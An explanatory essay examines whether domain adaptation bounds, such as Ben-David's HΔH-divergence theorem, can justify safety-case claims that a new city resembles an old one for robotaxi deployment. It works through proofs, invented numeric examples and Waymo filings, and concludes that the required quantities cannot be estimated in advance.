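# Domain adaptation theory as a basis for claims that two operating areas are similar

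## Operating areas, safety evidence and the claim that two areas are similar

Domain adaptation theory is the branch of machine learning theory that studies models trained and tested in one setting and then used in another. Its central results are inequalities, and the best known are by Shai Ben-David and colleagues, from 2006 and 2010. They give an upper limit on a model's error in the new setting, which is the sum of its error in the old setting, a distance between the two settings, and the combined error of the single model that does best across both.

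A company whose automated driving system has a good record in city A may want to start service in city B, where it has no safety evidence. The easiest argument available is a similarity claim, the claim that a new operating area is enough like an old one for the old safety evidence to count there. Companies that run automated vehicles face this problem each time they open in a new city. Waymo, the robotaxi company that Alphabet owns, had reached 14 cities by September 2026, according to *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (Compton, 2026).

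Domain adaptation theory seems a natural way to make a similarity claim exact, but it can do so only if someone can know the quantities in the inequality well enough for city B before the vehicles have a record there.

### The conditions a system is built for and the conditions it meets

An automated vehicle's operational design domain (ODD) specifies where and when it may drive. The usual definition, from the engineering society SAE International's standard J3016, is the set of operating conditions for which engineers designed the system, including limits on weather, place and time of day, and the presence or absence of certain kinds of traffic or road. *Formalization of Operational Domain and Operational Design Domain for Automated Vehicles* (Shakeri, 2024) quotes this definition and criticises it as vague. Waymo's ODD in California is wide. According to Waymo's *Advice Letter 0004* (2026),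 a filing to the state's Public Utilities Commission, it covers freeways, city streets and rural roads, every speed limit, every hour of the day, and all rain and fog, but excludes widespread snow or ice on the road.

The target operational domain (TOD) is the set of real conditions that a system will meet in a given place. ISO 34503 (ISO, 2023) distinguishes it from the operational design domain (ODD). An ODD is a specification of a vehicle, while a TOD describes an environment in which various vehicles might operate. Either can include conditions that the other does not. Where city B contains conditions outside the ODD, the vehicle needs a fallback, such as pulling over safely. ISO also acknowledges that no practical ODD definition will cover every attribute or occurrence in a TOD.

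An operational design domain (ODD) lists the conditions under which a vehicle may drive. Shakeri's example has three: motorways only, no pedestrians, and speeds up to 60 km/h. Each condition is either true or false at a given place and time, and the vehicle may drive if all are true. The list does not record how often anything happens, and that information isn't needed to decide whether the vehicle may drive at a given moment.

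*Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) models a TOD as a probability distribution over scenarios, because a system's chance of failure depends on how often it meets each one. A scenario is a traffic situation as it unfolds over time. The ISO definition describes the TOD as a set of conditions and leaves out frequency, which a safety estimate needs.

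An invented example shows how much scenario frequencies matter. Suppose scenarios are either dry or wet, and the system fails far more often in wet ones.

| | Share dry | Share wet | Failures per million dry scenarios | Failures per million wet scenarios | Failures per million overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| City A | 95% | 5% | 1 | 20 | 1.95 |
| City B | 70% | 30% | 1 | 20 | 6.70 |
| City C | 95% | 5% | 1 | 60 | 3.95 |

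All three cities have the same list of conditions, and one ODD covers them all. But the system fails about three and a half times as often in B as in A, solely because B is wetter. It rains as often in C as in A, but the failure rate in C is twice as high as in A because something about its wet streets, such as worn lane markings, makes them harder for the system to handle.

### Three strengths of similarity claim

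"City B is like city A" can therefore mean several things, and people who use the phrase seldom say which. The weakest version, the *conditions claim*, is that the same kinds of condition occur in both places. The *frequency claim* is stronger and says that they occur about equally often. The strongest, the *failure-rate claim*, is that the system fails about equally often in both places, or no more often in the new one. In the table, A and B satisfy only the conditions claim. A and C satisfy both the conditions claim and the frequency claim, but the failure-rate claim is false for them.

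Showing that a vehicle is safe requires the failure-rate claim. Philip Koopman, a Carnegie Mellon engineer, was the principal contributor to UL 4600, the main American safety standard for autonomous vehicles. In Mobility Engineering's *Underwriters Labs Publishes First AV Safety Standard*, he explained that "acceptably safe" means an acceptably low loss rate, and that the rate will not be zero. A list of an area's road types or a table of its rainfall does not give a loss rate.

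An operator can, however, inspect conditions and frequencies in advance. Maps and a site visit will settle most of a claim about conditions. Claims about frequencies can be checked against weather records, traffic counts and trial drives, and researchers have begun to quantify such comparisons. *Uncertainty-Aware Measurement of Scenario Suite Representativeness for Autonomous Systems* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and colleagues, 2025) divides five factors (weather, road, time of day, traffic and speed) into two levels each, which gives 32 categories, and measures the distance between the category frequencies in a set of test scenarios and those in the TOD. The result is an interval because the true TOD frequencies can only be estimated from limited data. The method does not yield a failure rate.

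Failures accumulate slowly, even in a large fleet. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) breaks down crash reports by city, software version and period. The largest cell, one version in Phoenix over one quarter, contains only a few dozen crashes. For a city where the service has not opened, the count is zero, which gives no evidence about how safe the service would be there.

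A little algebra shows exactly what is missing. Write $p(k)$ for the share of scenarios of type $k$ in a city, and $r(k)$ for the system's chance of failing in a scenario of that type. The overall failure rate is the sum of $p(k)\,r(k)$ over all types, and the difference between the two cities splits into two parts:

$$\text{rate}_B-\text{rate}_A=\sum_k \big(p_B(k)-p_A(k)\big)\,r_A(k)\;+\;\sum_k p_B(k)\,\big(r_B(k)-r_A(k)\big)$$

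The first sum contains only frequencies and the record from A, so an operator can estimate it before moving. It accounts for the whole gap between A and B in the table (4.75 failures per million). The second sum contains $r_B$, the chance of failure in the new city within each type of scenario, which an operator cannot learn by studying weather or traffic counts. This second sum accounts for the whole gap between A and C (2 failures per million).

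There are two ordinary reasons why $r$ might change from one city to another. First, categories are coarse. "Adverse weather, urban, night, heavy traffic" covers many streets, and the mix within the category can differ between cities even when the category is equally common in both. Finer categories help with this but need far more data. Second, the correct action may differ. In most of the United States a driver may turn right at a red light after stopping, but in New York City the same turn is illegal unless a sign permits it. Two junctions can therefore look alike to every sensor on the car and still require opposite behaviour, a difference that finer weather categories would not detect.

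In practice, people use judgement to infer failure rates from scenario frequencies. A worked example in Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues' 2026 paper compares winter and summer driving in one city. Adverse scenarios make up 14% of the winter total and 9% of the summer total, and from that drop an assessor assigns 90% confidence to the statement that summer is no worse than winter. This is reasonable for one city in two seasons, where the streets and rules stay the same. It would be harder to justify between two cities. If the system failed twice as often per adverse scenario in the new city, it would have more failures with 9% adverse scenarios than it had with 14% in the old one.

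### What a safety case must cover when the area changes

A claim that two operating areas are similar would appear in a safety case, which *Frequently Asked Questions for the ANSI/UL 4600 safety standard* describes as "an explanation of how and why an autonomous vehicle is safe". UL 4600 is built around safety cases, which are structured arguments that set out safety goals and support each with evidence. Koopman and Widen (2024) point out that the standard's definition ties safety to a given application in a given environment, so a safety case for city A is about safety in city A. ULSE, the standards organisation behind UL 4600, describes a US federal bill, the BUILD America 250 Act, that would require makers of automated trucks to use a safety case to show that their trucks are at least as safe as conventional ones.

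Under UL 4600, the scope of the safety argument depends on the operating area. UL gives the example that a safety case must credibly argue that the vehicle will detect relevant objects within the limits of its intended operational design domain (ODD), so a wider ODD requires a wider argument. The standard includes long lists of points to consider, but ANSI, the American standards institute, describes them as non-exhaustive and expects design teams to add whatever their own ODD makes relevant. According to The Robot Report, the standard's provisions on verification and testing also cover updates to the safety case. UL 4600 gives no formula for how many miles in area B a million miles in area A should count as, and leaves that decision to the developer. This fits the standard's general approach, which *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) calls explicitly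 non-prescriptive about methods.

Developers have little other guidance. *ODD Change Management*, from the German software engineering institute Fraunhofer IESE, gives the example of a company that has assured its system for Japan and wants to enter Europe, where much is the same but some things are new. The institute's researchers found no established methods for modelling and documenting ODDs in a form suited to safety engineering. According to Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues, assessors usually either reuse the old operating record in full or discard it. Some statistical models instead give the old record partial weight, and these are the main alternative to the approach from domain adaptation.

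### How an operator words the claim

Waymo has published more about its expansion than most companies, and its wording mixes the three strengths. In November 2025 it announced driverless operation in Miami, Dallas, Houston, San Antonio and Orlando. Waymo's *Safe, Routine, Ready* describes the same procedure for every new city. The company compares its driving there with "a proven baseline", identifies local peculiarities, and refines the software where necessary. The post adds that these peculiarities are "becoming fewer with every city". This comes close to a failure-rate claim, because Waymo is comparing driving performance rather than the weather. But the post does not name the measure of performance or the size of difference that would delay a launch. A comparison over a few months of trial driving can also only use events much more common than serious crashes.

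In its January 2026 filing for San Diego, Sacramento and other parts of California, Waymo instead states that, apart from the map, the description of its ODD is unchanged from the one California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) had approved the previous March. This is almost a pure conditions claim. Waymo adds that, in its experience, its technology has proved "highly transferable to new environments", and promises to complete a validation process before driverless operation in any new area. San Diego's transit agency protested against the filing, and Waymo replied that the protest was an attempt to reopen questions the commission had already decided. Approval came in August 2026, according to CBS News' *Waymo approved to start rides in Sacramento, San Diego* (2026).

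In the safety plan attached to the filing, Waymo writes that its team studies the local way of driving and updates the software before its vehicles drive in a new area. This is sensible, but it means that the system that starts in B is slightly different from the one that produced the safety record in A. A claim that the two cities are similar therefore covers only part of the change.

A conditions claim guarantees little, as events in November 2026 showed. KTVU's *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways due to 'imminent hazard'* (2026) reported that the company had to leave the state's freeways, and that Waymo linked the order to recent encounters with construction zones on Highway 101. Freeways were on the approved list, and Waymo already had long experience in the area. The single ODD entry "freeways" covers both an empty road at noon and a night closure with cones and diverted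 lanes. Waymo's statement of its ODD has no separate heading for temporary road structures, although ISO's taxonomy does.

### Source, target and error rate

In domain adaptation theory, city A, where the evidence comes from, is the *source*, and city B, where the system is to work, is the *target*. A *domain* consists of a probability distribution over inputs and a rule that gives the right response to each input. A and B can therefore differ because their inputs come in different proportions, or because the same input calls for a different response, as with the red light. The *error rate* of a system in a domain is the probability that it responds wrongly to an input drawn from that domain.

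Domain adaptation theory fits driving imperfectly, because a car makes thousands of small choices a minute, many with several acceptable answers, and most wrong choices do no harm. The simplest way to apply the theory is to treat a whole scenario as one input and a hazardous failure as an error, so the error rate is the probability of such a failure per scenario. A claim about failure rates is then a claim about source and target error, which are the subject of the theory.

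An operator who claims that two areas are similar relies on the same intuition as domain adaptation theory. *Domain-Adversarial Neural Networks* (2014) assumes that error in the source should be a good guide to error in the target when the two distributions are similar. *How Many Domains Suffice for Domain Generalization?* (2025) studies how many settings a learner must sample before it can cope with the rest, and finds that one is enough in the extreme case where all the domains are similar. The operator's argument therefore depends on what "similar" means and on whether anyone can check it.

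No published safety case for an automated vehicle appears to use a domain adaptation bound. *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis* (2025) is among the nearest candidates, but it bases its safety argument for automated valet parking on evidence about data, training and testing. Most safety cases are private, however, so the lack of a published example is limited evidence that developers don't use these bounds. Even a formal assessment report under UL 4600 records how far a developer has met the standard's requirements but leaves out the contents of the safety case.

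## The basic bound and its proof

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010) prove two bounds on target error in *A theory of learning from different domains*. Theorem 1 compares the two areas in every respect, while Theorem 2 compares them only in the respects that matter to a chosen family of decision rules. People who refer to "the" domain adaptation bound usually mean Theorem 2.

Both theorems concern yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to brake. Let $D_S$ be the distribution of inputs in the source and $D_T$ the distribution in the target. The functions $f_S$ and $f_T$ give the right response to each input in the source and the target, with 1 for "brake" and 0 for "don't brake". A decision rule $h$, which the theory calls a hypothesis, also assigns 0 or 1 to each input. Its error rates in the source and the target are $\varepsilon_S(h)$ and $\varepsilon_T(h)$.

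### Theorem 1

For any rule $h$,

$$\varepsilon_T(h)\;\le\;\varepsilon_S(h)\;+\;d_1(D_S,D_T)\;+\;\min\big\{E_{D_S}|f_S-f_T|,\;E_{D_T}|f_S-f_T|\big\}$$

The variation distance $d_1$ is twice the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to the same event. The term in braces measures how often the right response differs between the areas, using the input frequencies of whichever area gives the smaller figure.

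The proof moves from source to target in two steps. The first step replaces the source's right responses with the target's and keeps the source's input distribution. This can change whether $h$ is wrong only on inputs where $f_S$ and $f_T$ differ, so the error grows by at most $E_{D_S}|f_S-f_T|$. The second step replaces the source's input distribution with the target's. The set of inputs on which $h$ is wrong stays fixed, so its probability grows by at most the largest difference, over all sets, between the probabilities that the two distributions give to the same set. Taking the steps in the opposite order gives the version with $E_{D_T}$.

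That largest difference is the total variation distance, which is half of $d_1$, so the proof gives a tighter bound than the theorem states. *Generic Analysis of Domain Adaptation by Divergence Notions* (Feng and Tian, 2024), a set of lecture slides, states the theorem with the total variation distance instead.

Ben-David and colleagues objected to the variation distance in Theorem 1 for two reasons. Nobody can estimate it accurately from samples unless the distributions have some known structure. It is also too strict, because it takes the maximum over all events, including many that could not be the set of mistakes made by any rule under consideration.

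### Theorem 2 and its symbols

The remedy is to fix a hypothesis class $H$, the set of decision rules under consideration. For a neural network, $H$ might contain every decision rule that some setting of its weights can produce.

For two rules $h$ and $h'$ in $H$, write $\varepsilon_S(h,h')$ for how often they disagree in the source and $\varepsilon_T(h,h')$ for how often they disagree in the target. Each pair of rules has a set of inputs on which one answers 1 and the other 0, and $H\Delta H$ is the collection of all such sets. The HΔH-divergence is twice the largest change in any pair's rate of disagreement:

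$$d_{H\Delta H}(D_S,D_T)=2\sup_{h,h'\in H}\big|\varepsilon_S(h,h')-\varepsilon_T(h,h')\big|$$

It runs from 0 to 2, and the right responses play no part in it. They come in through the joint optimal error $\lambda$, the smallest sum of source error and target error that any single rule in $H$ achieves:

$$\lambda=\min_{h\in H}\big[\varepsilon_S(h)+\varepsilon_T(h)\big]$$

The rule that achieves this minimum is the ideal joint hypothesis, $h^*$.

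Now take $m'$ unlabelled inputs from each area, meaning inputs without their right responses, and let $\hat d_{H\Delta H}$ be the divergence between the two samples. Theorem 2 states that, with probability at least $1-\delta$ over the choice of samples, every rule $h$ in $H$ satisfies

$$\varepsilon_T(h)\;\le\;\varepsilon_S(h)+\tfrac12\hat d_{H\Delta H}+4\sqrt{\frac{2d\log(2m')+\log(2/\delta)}{m'}}+\lambda$$

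The square root is the sampling term, which allows for the difference between the samples and the areas they came from. In it, $d$ is the VC dimension of $H$, a measure of how rich the class is. *Optimal Bounds on the VC-dimension* (Csikós, Kupavskii and Mustafa, 2018) gives the standard definition: a class shatters a set of points if its members can pick out every possible subset, and the VC dimension is the size of the largest set it shatters. Straight lines in the plane can separate three suitably placed points in all eight ways but can never do so for four, so their VC dimension is 3. Some classes have an infinite VC dimension even though a single number specifies each rule. *A Survey on Domain Adaptation Theory* (Redko, Morvant and colleagues, 2020) gives a family of sine waves as an example.

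The sampling term is about 0.19 for a class of VC dimension $d = 1$, with 10,000 inputs from each area and $\delta$ at 5%. It grows roughly with the square root of $d$.

The 2 in front of $d$ comes from a one-sentence argument by Ben-David and colleagues that the VC dimension of $H\Delta H$ is at most twice that of $H$. Similar claims have been wrong before. According to Csikós and colleagues, several papers in learning theory falsely assumed that the VC dimension of unions and intersections of half-spaces grows only in proportion to the number of half-spaces. *Some model-theoretic consequences of high-arity uniform convergence, part I* (2026) proves a bound for every class, with a larger constant of 9.09. The proof uses a counting argument. To shatter $n$ points, $H\Delta H$ must produce $2^n$ patterns, each from a pair of rules in $H$, and a class of small VC dimension does not have enough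 pairs.

The difference is small in practice. Theorem 2 uses only half the divergence, and so only half its sampling error, but the printed formula includes the full error. Halving the sampling-error term and replacing 2 with 9.09 makes the term about 7% larger than the printed version.

### The proof, line by line

The proof uses a triangle inequality: the disagreement between $f_1$ and $f_2$ is at most the disagreement between $f_1$ and $f_3$ plus that between $f_3$ and $f_2$. If $f_1$ and $f_2$ differ on an input, $f_3$ must differ from at least one of them there, because it cannot match both. Averaging over inputs gives the inequality.

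Apply it in the target to $h$, the right response $f_T$ and the ideal joint hypothesis $h^*$:

$$\varepsilon_T(h)\le\varepsilon_T(h^*)+\varepsilon_T(h,h^*)$$

Next, carry the disagreement between $h$ and $h^*$ back to the source. This costs at most the change in their rate of disagreement:

$$\varepsilon_T(h,h^*)\le\varepsilon_S(h,h^*)+\big|\varepsilon_T(h,h^*)-\varepsilon_S(h,h^*)\big|$$

Both rules belong to $H$, so the change cannot exceed the largest change for any pair in $H$, which is half the HΔH-divergence:

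$$\varepsilon_T(h,h^*)\le\varepsilon_S(h,h^*)+\tfrac12 d_{H\Delta H}(D_S,D_T)$$

Use the triangle inequality again, this time in the source, with $f_S$ as the third rule:

$$\varepsilon_S(h,h^*)\le\varepsilon_S(h)+\varepsilon_S(h^*)$$

Put the lines together. The two errors of $h^*$ add up to $\lambda$, and what remains is

$$\varepsilon_T(h)\le\varepsilon_S(h)+\tfrac12 d_{H\Delta H}(D_S,D_T)+\lambda$$

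The last step of the proof replaces the true divergence with its value in the samples plus the sampling term. The proof does not assume that the right responses are the same in both areas, and $\lambda$ includes any difference between them.

The first version of the theorem had an error in the step that compares rates of disagreement. *Analysis of Representations for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues, 2006) assumed the same labelling rule for both domains and used a different distance, $d_H$, which is twice the largest difference between the domains in how often any *single* rule in $H$ outputs 1.

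An invented example shows why single rules are not enough. Suppose the inputs are junctions in two cities, the law in both cities requires a stop wherever there is a stop sign, and $H$ contains two rules, "stop at a sign" and "stop at a painted line". In the source city, half the junctions have both a sign and a line, and the rest have neither. In the target city, half have a sign and half have a line, but independently of each other. Each rule stops the car equally often in both cities, so $d_H$ is 0. The sign rule is always right, so $\lambda$ is also 0. The line rule makes no mistakes in the source, so the 2006 bound on its target error is 0, but it is wrong at half of the target junctions. The two rules never disagree in the source and disagree at half the junctions in the target, so half the $H\Delta H$-divergence is 0.5, and the bound in Theorem 2 equals the line rule's target error.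 Blitzer, Crammer and colleagues introduced $H\Delta H$ in 2007, in *Learning Bounds for Domain Adaptation*, and described the change as "a small correction".

### An example with three conditions

Suppose a car meets only three conditions, in order of increasing urgency: (a) a clear road, (b) a pedestrian waiting at the kerb, and (c) a pedestrian on the crossing. Their shares are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 in the source city and 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 in the target city. In both cities the car should brake at b and c. $H$ contains the four threshold rules: brake at all three conditions, at b and c, only at c, or never. The shares are exact, so the bound has no sampling term.

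"Never brake" and "brake at c only" disagree only at c, which makes up 0.2 of the source and 0.3 of the target. Their rate of disagreement therefore changes by 0.1. None of the other five pairs changes by more, so half the divergence is 0.1. The rule "brake at b and c" is right everywhere, so $\lambda$ is 0. The bound for each rule is therefore its source error plus 0.1.

| Rule | Wrong at | Source error | Target error | Bound on target error |
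|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never brake | b and c | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Brake at c only | b | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| Brake at b and c | nothing | 0 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Always brake | a | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.6 |

The bound is exact for "never brake". It is loose for "always brake", which does better in the target because clear roads are rarer there. The theorem does not lower the bound when a change between the areas reduces a rule's error.

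With only three conditions, half the HΔH-divergence equals the total variation distance, so the restriction to $H$ gives no smaller value. With four conditions, the two can differ. Suppose the four shares, listed in order of urgency, change by −0.1, +0.1, −0.1 and +0.1 between source and target. The total variation distance is 0.2, the combined rise of the second and fourth conditions. But two threshold rules can disagree only on a run of consecutive conditions, and the total share of any such run changes by at most 0.1, so half the divergence is 0.1.

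Now suppose that, in the three-condition example, cars in the target are no longer supposed to stop for someone who is only waiting at the kerb, so braking at b is an error there. The shares are unchanged, so half the divergence is still 0.1. But no rule in $H$ is now right in both places. "Brake at c only" is wrong at b in the source, and "brake at b and c" is wrong at b in the target. Each has a combined error of 0.3, and the other two rules do worse, so $\lambda$ rises from 0 to 0.3.

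A system that brakes at b and c makes no errors in the source but is wrong 30% of the time in the target. The bound holds, because 0 + 0.1 + 0.3 = 0.4, which exceeds the target error of 0.3. Without $\lambda$, the calculated bound would be 0.1, a third of the true error, and counting pedestrians in the new city would not reveal the mistake. Finding $\lambda$ requires knowing the right responses in the target, and an operator arriving in a new city has little of that knowledge.

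### What the theorem was for

The theorem came from the study of learning, where a learner has labelled data from the source but little or none from the target, and must still choose a rule. It covers every rule in $H$ at once because the learner chooses after looking at the data, and the guarantee has to hold for whichever rule is chosen.

The 2006 experiments show how the bound is meant to be used. Ben-David and colleagues trained a program that labels words as nouns, verbs and so on using the Wall Street Journal, then applied it to biomedical abstracts, comparing three ways of representing the text. With the original features, the training loss was only 0.003, but the two kinds of text could be told apart almost perfectly (a distance of 1.80 out of a possible 2), and the error on the abstracts was 25.3%. A random projection of the features cut the distance to 0.22 but destroyed useful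 information, which raised the training loss to 0.254 and the error to 56.1%. A method that kept both the loss (0.07) and the distance (0.21) low had the smallest error, 21.6%.

The theorem can help in designing a learner even when it gives no usable bound on the error. The distances in that experiment were approximations that gave no valid ceiling on the error, as its authors acknowledged, but they still helped to explain which representation worked best. In the 2010 experiments, on Amazon product reviews, Ben-David and colleagues wrote that they had far too little data for meaningful numerical bounds, and used the theory to decide how much weight to give source and target examples. On their figures, a learner with more than about 3,130 labelled target examples should ignore the source data. Both uses only required ranking the options, but an operator making a similarity claim needs the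 value of the bound itself, because the question is whether the failure rate in city B is low enough.

### One fixed system

A safety case concerns one system, already built and tested. If the engineers did not tune it on the test scenarios, an ordinary confidence interval will do for its source failure rate, and the VC dimension does not enter into that estimate. It might then seem natural to apply Theorem 2 with a class $H$ that contains only this system. A rule never disagrees with itself, so the divergence is 0. But $\lambda$ is now the system's own source error plus its own target error, and the theorem reduces to

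$$\varepsilon_T(h)\le 2\,\varepsilon_S(h)+\varepsilon_T(h)$$

This is true of any system anywhere. Redko and colleagues discuss this one-rule case as a weakness of Theorem 2 compared with a later bound.

$H$ must therefore contain other rules, and the operator has to choose them even though none will be used for driving. Adding rules can only lower $\lambda$ and raise the divergence, if it changes them at all. The bound can be loose even if city B is an exact copy of city A. The divergence is then 0, but $\lambda$ is twice the error of the best rule in $H$, so for a system that uses the best rule, the bound is three times its real error. Feng and Tian point out this factor of three, which Theorem 1 does not have.

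For a fixed system there is a shorter route that needs no $H$ and no $\lambda$. Consider each situation $x$ together with its outcome $y$, which can be the right response or simply a record of whether the system failed. Let $P_S$ and $P_T$ be the distributions of these pairs in the two areas, and let $F$ be the set of pairs that count as failures. The source failure rate is $P_S(F)$, the target failure rate is $P_T(F)$, and

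$$P_T(F)=P_S(F)+\big[P_T(F)-P_S(F)\big]\;\le\;P_S(F)+\sup_E\big|P_T(E)-P_S(E)\big|$$

where $E$ ranges over all events. The target failure rate is thus at most the source failure rate plus the total variation distance over situations and outcomes together. Siry, Webster and colleagues (2020), in *On the Theoretical Equivalence of Several Trade-Off Curves Assessing Statistical Proximity*, state this bound and call it over-pessimistic, since the system's failures are one particular event and the distance is a maximum over all of them. Theorem 1, in its tighter form, follows from it: the distance over pairs is at most the distance over inputs plus the difference in right responses.

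In the three-condition example, with braking right at b and c in both cities, the distance over pairs is 0.1, the same as for the inputs alone. When braking becomes wrong at b in the target, the pair "b, should brake" falls from 0.3 to 0 and the pair "b, should not brake" rises from 0 to 0.3, which raises the distance over pairs to 0.4. For the system with the perfect source record, the ceiling is 0.4, the same as under Theorem 2, and the true error is 0.3.

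That distance is hard to estimate. Trial drives can show how often each situation occurs in city B, but to get outcomes, somebody has to judge the right response in each situation, or the system has to drive there and sometimes fail. Feng and Tian use self-driving as their example of a target where data are hard to collect. An operator with enough outcomes from B to estimate the distance would not need it, because they could estimate the failure rate directly from the same records. The failure rate is the frequency of one event, which takes far less data to estimate than the largest difference over all events.

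Cities A and C from the earlier table have equal rainfall but different failure rates on wet streets. The distance between their distributions over pairs of weather and failure is 2 per million. Adding that to A's failure rate of 1.95 per million gives 3.95 per million, which is exactly C's rate. But calculating the distance requires C's failure rates, which the operator wanted to find out.

Assuming covariate shift avoids this problem. Under this assumption, input frequencies change but the right response to each input does not. The distance over pairs then equals the distance over inputs, which can at least be measured. A and B in the same table satisfy the assumption, and their distance is 0.25, the change in the share of wet scenarios. The upper bound for B is then about 250,000 failures per million scenarios, while the true rate is 6.70 per million.

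## Measuring the distance between two areas

The distance of 0.25 between the dry city and the wet one came from shares given in the example. A real operator has only samples, perhaps years of recorded scenes from city A and a few weeks of trial drives in city B. Whether the operator can estimate a usable distance from these samples depends on which differences between the cities it tries to detect.

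### Total variation and finite samples

No finite sample can reliably estimate the total variation distance without some assumption about the distributions. Suppose scenes come in $n$ types, and someone picks half of the types at random. If cities A and B both draw their scenes evenly from the chosen half, the distance between them is 0. If A draws from the chosen half and B from the other half, the distance is 1. If an operator records $m$ scenes in each city, with $m$ much smaller than $\sqrt n$, almost certainly no type turns up twice. In both cases the operator has a list of $2m$ different types, chosen at random, so the data look the same whether the cities are identical or have nothing in common. Only repeats could distinguish the two cases, and they stay rare until $m$ approaches $\sqrt n$. Camera images practically never repeat, so for them $n$ is effectively infinite.

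*Minimax Estimation of the L_1 Distance* (Jiao, Han and Weissman, 2017) cites an even more negative result about the Bayes error, the lowest error rate that any classifier could achieve when guessing which of two equally likely distributions an input came from. The Bayes error is half the difference between one and the total variation distance, so an estimate of one gives an estimate of the other. For every sample size and every method of estimation, there are distributions for which the estimate of the Bayes error is wrong by almost 1/4 on average. The Bayes error always lies between 0 and 1/2, so an operator who collected no data and always answered 1/4 would never be wrong by more than 1/4.

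Sorting scenes into a finite number $S$ of categories makes estimation possible, but it still takes many samples. According to Jiao and colleagues, comparing the observed frequencies directly takes many more samples than there are categories, and even the best method takes well over $S/\ln S$. Testing whether a distribution is exactly equal to a known one or far from it takes only about $\sqrt S$ samples. But two cities never have exactly the same distribution, so an operator has to allow some tolerance. Canonne, Jain and colleagues (2021) show in *The Price of Tolerance in Distribution Testing* that deciding whether a distance is below a tolerance or above twice that tolerance takes about $S/\log S$ samples, nearly as many as there are categories.

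### A limited class of tests

The solution is to look for fewer differences. Kifer, Ben-David and Gehrke (2004), in *Detecting Change in Data Streams*, found total variation too sensitive for detecting when a stream of data has changed. Their example is two distributions that differ only on numbers whose ninth decimal digit is 5. Such distributions can be far apart in total variation, although hardly anybody would care about the difference.

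The $\mathcal A$-distance depends on a collection $\mathcal A$ of events that the user cares about. It is twice the largest difference between the probabilities of any one event in $\mathcal A$ under the two distributions. Someone monitoring environmental change across a region might choose all the rectangles or circles on a map. The HΔH-divergence is an $\mathcal A$-distance in which each event is the set of inputs where some pair of rules in $H$ disagrees.

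A limited collection helps because of a race between two quantities. For a single event chosen in advance, the chance that its frequency in $m$ samples is wrong by more than some margin shrinks exponentially as $m$ grows. With many events there are many chances to be wrong. But events that pick out the same members of a sample are interchangeable there, and a class of VC dimension $d$ can pick out only about $(2m)^d$ different subsets of $2m$ points. An exponentially small chance multiplied by a polynomial number of subsets still goes to zero. Lemma 1 of the 2010 paper by Ben-David and colleagues puts this as an inequality, which holds with probability at least $1-\delta$:

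$$d_H\;\le\;\hat d_H+4\sqrt{\frac{d\log(2m)+\log(2/\delta)}{m}}$$

The sampling term in Theorem 2 is the same expression with $2d$ in place of $d$. It does not depend on the number of possible inputs, so unlike total variation, the method works for images.

Kifer and colleagues also proposed a variant that suits rare conditions because it measures each change relative to how common the event is. If a condition never occurs in A and makes up a share $\eta$ of scenes in B, the number of samples the variant needs to detect it grows roughly with $1/\eta$. For the ordinary $\mathcal A$-distance, the number needed to guarantee detection grows with $1/\eta^2$.

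### Turning a classifier into a distance

To measure the distance in practice, an operator collects equal numbers of inputs from the two cities and labels each with the city it came from. The operator then trains a classifier to predict the city and measures its error rate $e$ on inputs held back from training. The distance is $2(1-2e)$.

The formula follows from counting mistakes. Let $A$ be the set of inputs for which the classifier answers "city B". It is wrong on source inputs inside $A$ and on target inputs outside it, and the two cities supply half the inputs each, so

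$$e=\tfrac12\big[P_S(A)+1-P_T(A)\big],\qquad\text{and hence}\qquad 2\big(P_T(A)-P_S(A)\big)=2(1-2e).$$

The classifier with the lowest error therefore identifies the event on which the cities differ most (Lemma 2 of the 2010 paper). The distance ranges from 0, when the classifier does no better than chance, to 2, when it makes no errors. In the 2006 experiment on newspaper and biomedical text, the distance for the original features was 1.80, which corresponds to a classifier that mistook the source of about 5% of examples.

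Theorem 2 adds half the distance between the two areas to the source error. A distance of 1.8 adds 0.9, so a system with a perfect record in A could fail in nine out of ten scenarios in B without violating the bound.

The measured distance can also be too small, because the theorem calls for the best classifier in $H\Delta H$ and a trained one may be much worse. The earlier example shows this: stop signs and painted lines always went together in the source city but occurred independently in the target city.

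| What the classifier can use | Error in naming the city | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| The sign alone, or the line alone | 50% | 0 |
| A weighted sum of the two, with a threshold | 37.5% | 0.5 |
| Whether exactly one of the two is present | 25% | 1 |

Only the last row gives the HΔH-divergence. An operator who trained a linear classifier would report half the true value and could not tell from the results that it was too low.

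One can check every possibility with two features, but not with thousands. Ben-David and colleagues noted in 2006 that even for linear classifiers, approximating the lowest achievable error is NP-hard, which means that no known method does it efficiently in every case. They trained an ordinary linear classifier instead, so their distances gave no valid upper bound on the error. The 2010 experiments on product reviews used the same substitute. For two of the source categories, books and DVDs, this understated distance was by itself still well above 1/2, the error that random guessing can achieve.

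A trained classifier easily provides a lower bound on the divergence. Once training is over, the classifier is a single fixed test, so ordinary statistics apply to its error. With 10,000 held-out scenes from each city and an error of 5%, the 95% confidence interval for its distance is about 1.79 to 1.81. The true divergence is at least as large as the classifier's distance, provided that the classifier's test belongs to $H\Delta H$. A safety argument needs an upper bound, and no comparably easy method gives one.

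### How many samples the ceiling takes

Even if someone could find the best classifier, the sampling term would have to be small. The formula in Theorem 2 gives the following values when $\delta$ is 5%.

| VC dimension of $H$ | Inputs from each area | Sampling term |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 million | 0.07 |
| 10 | 100 trillion | 0.00001 |
| 1,601 | 1 million | 0.86 |
| 10 million | 1 million | 68 |
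| 10 million | 7.5 billion | 1 |

A VC dimension of 10 describes a very simple class, such as linear rules with nine features. With a million inputs from each area, the term adds 70,000 failures per million scenarios to the bound. Reducing the term to 10 per million, which is still higher than the total failure rate of any city in the earlier table, takes about $10^{14}$ inputs from each area. A car recording one scenario a minute nonstop would need about 200 million years to collect that many from one area.

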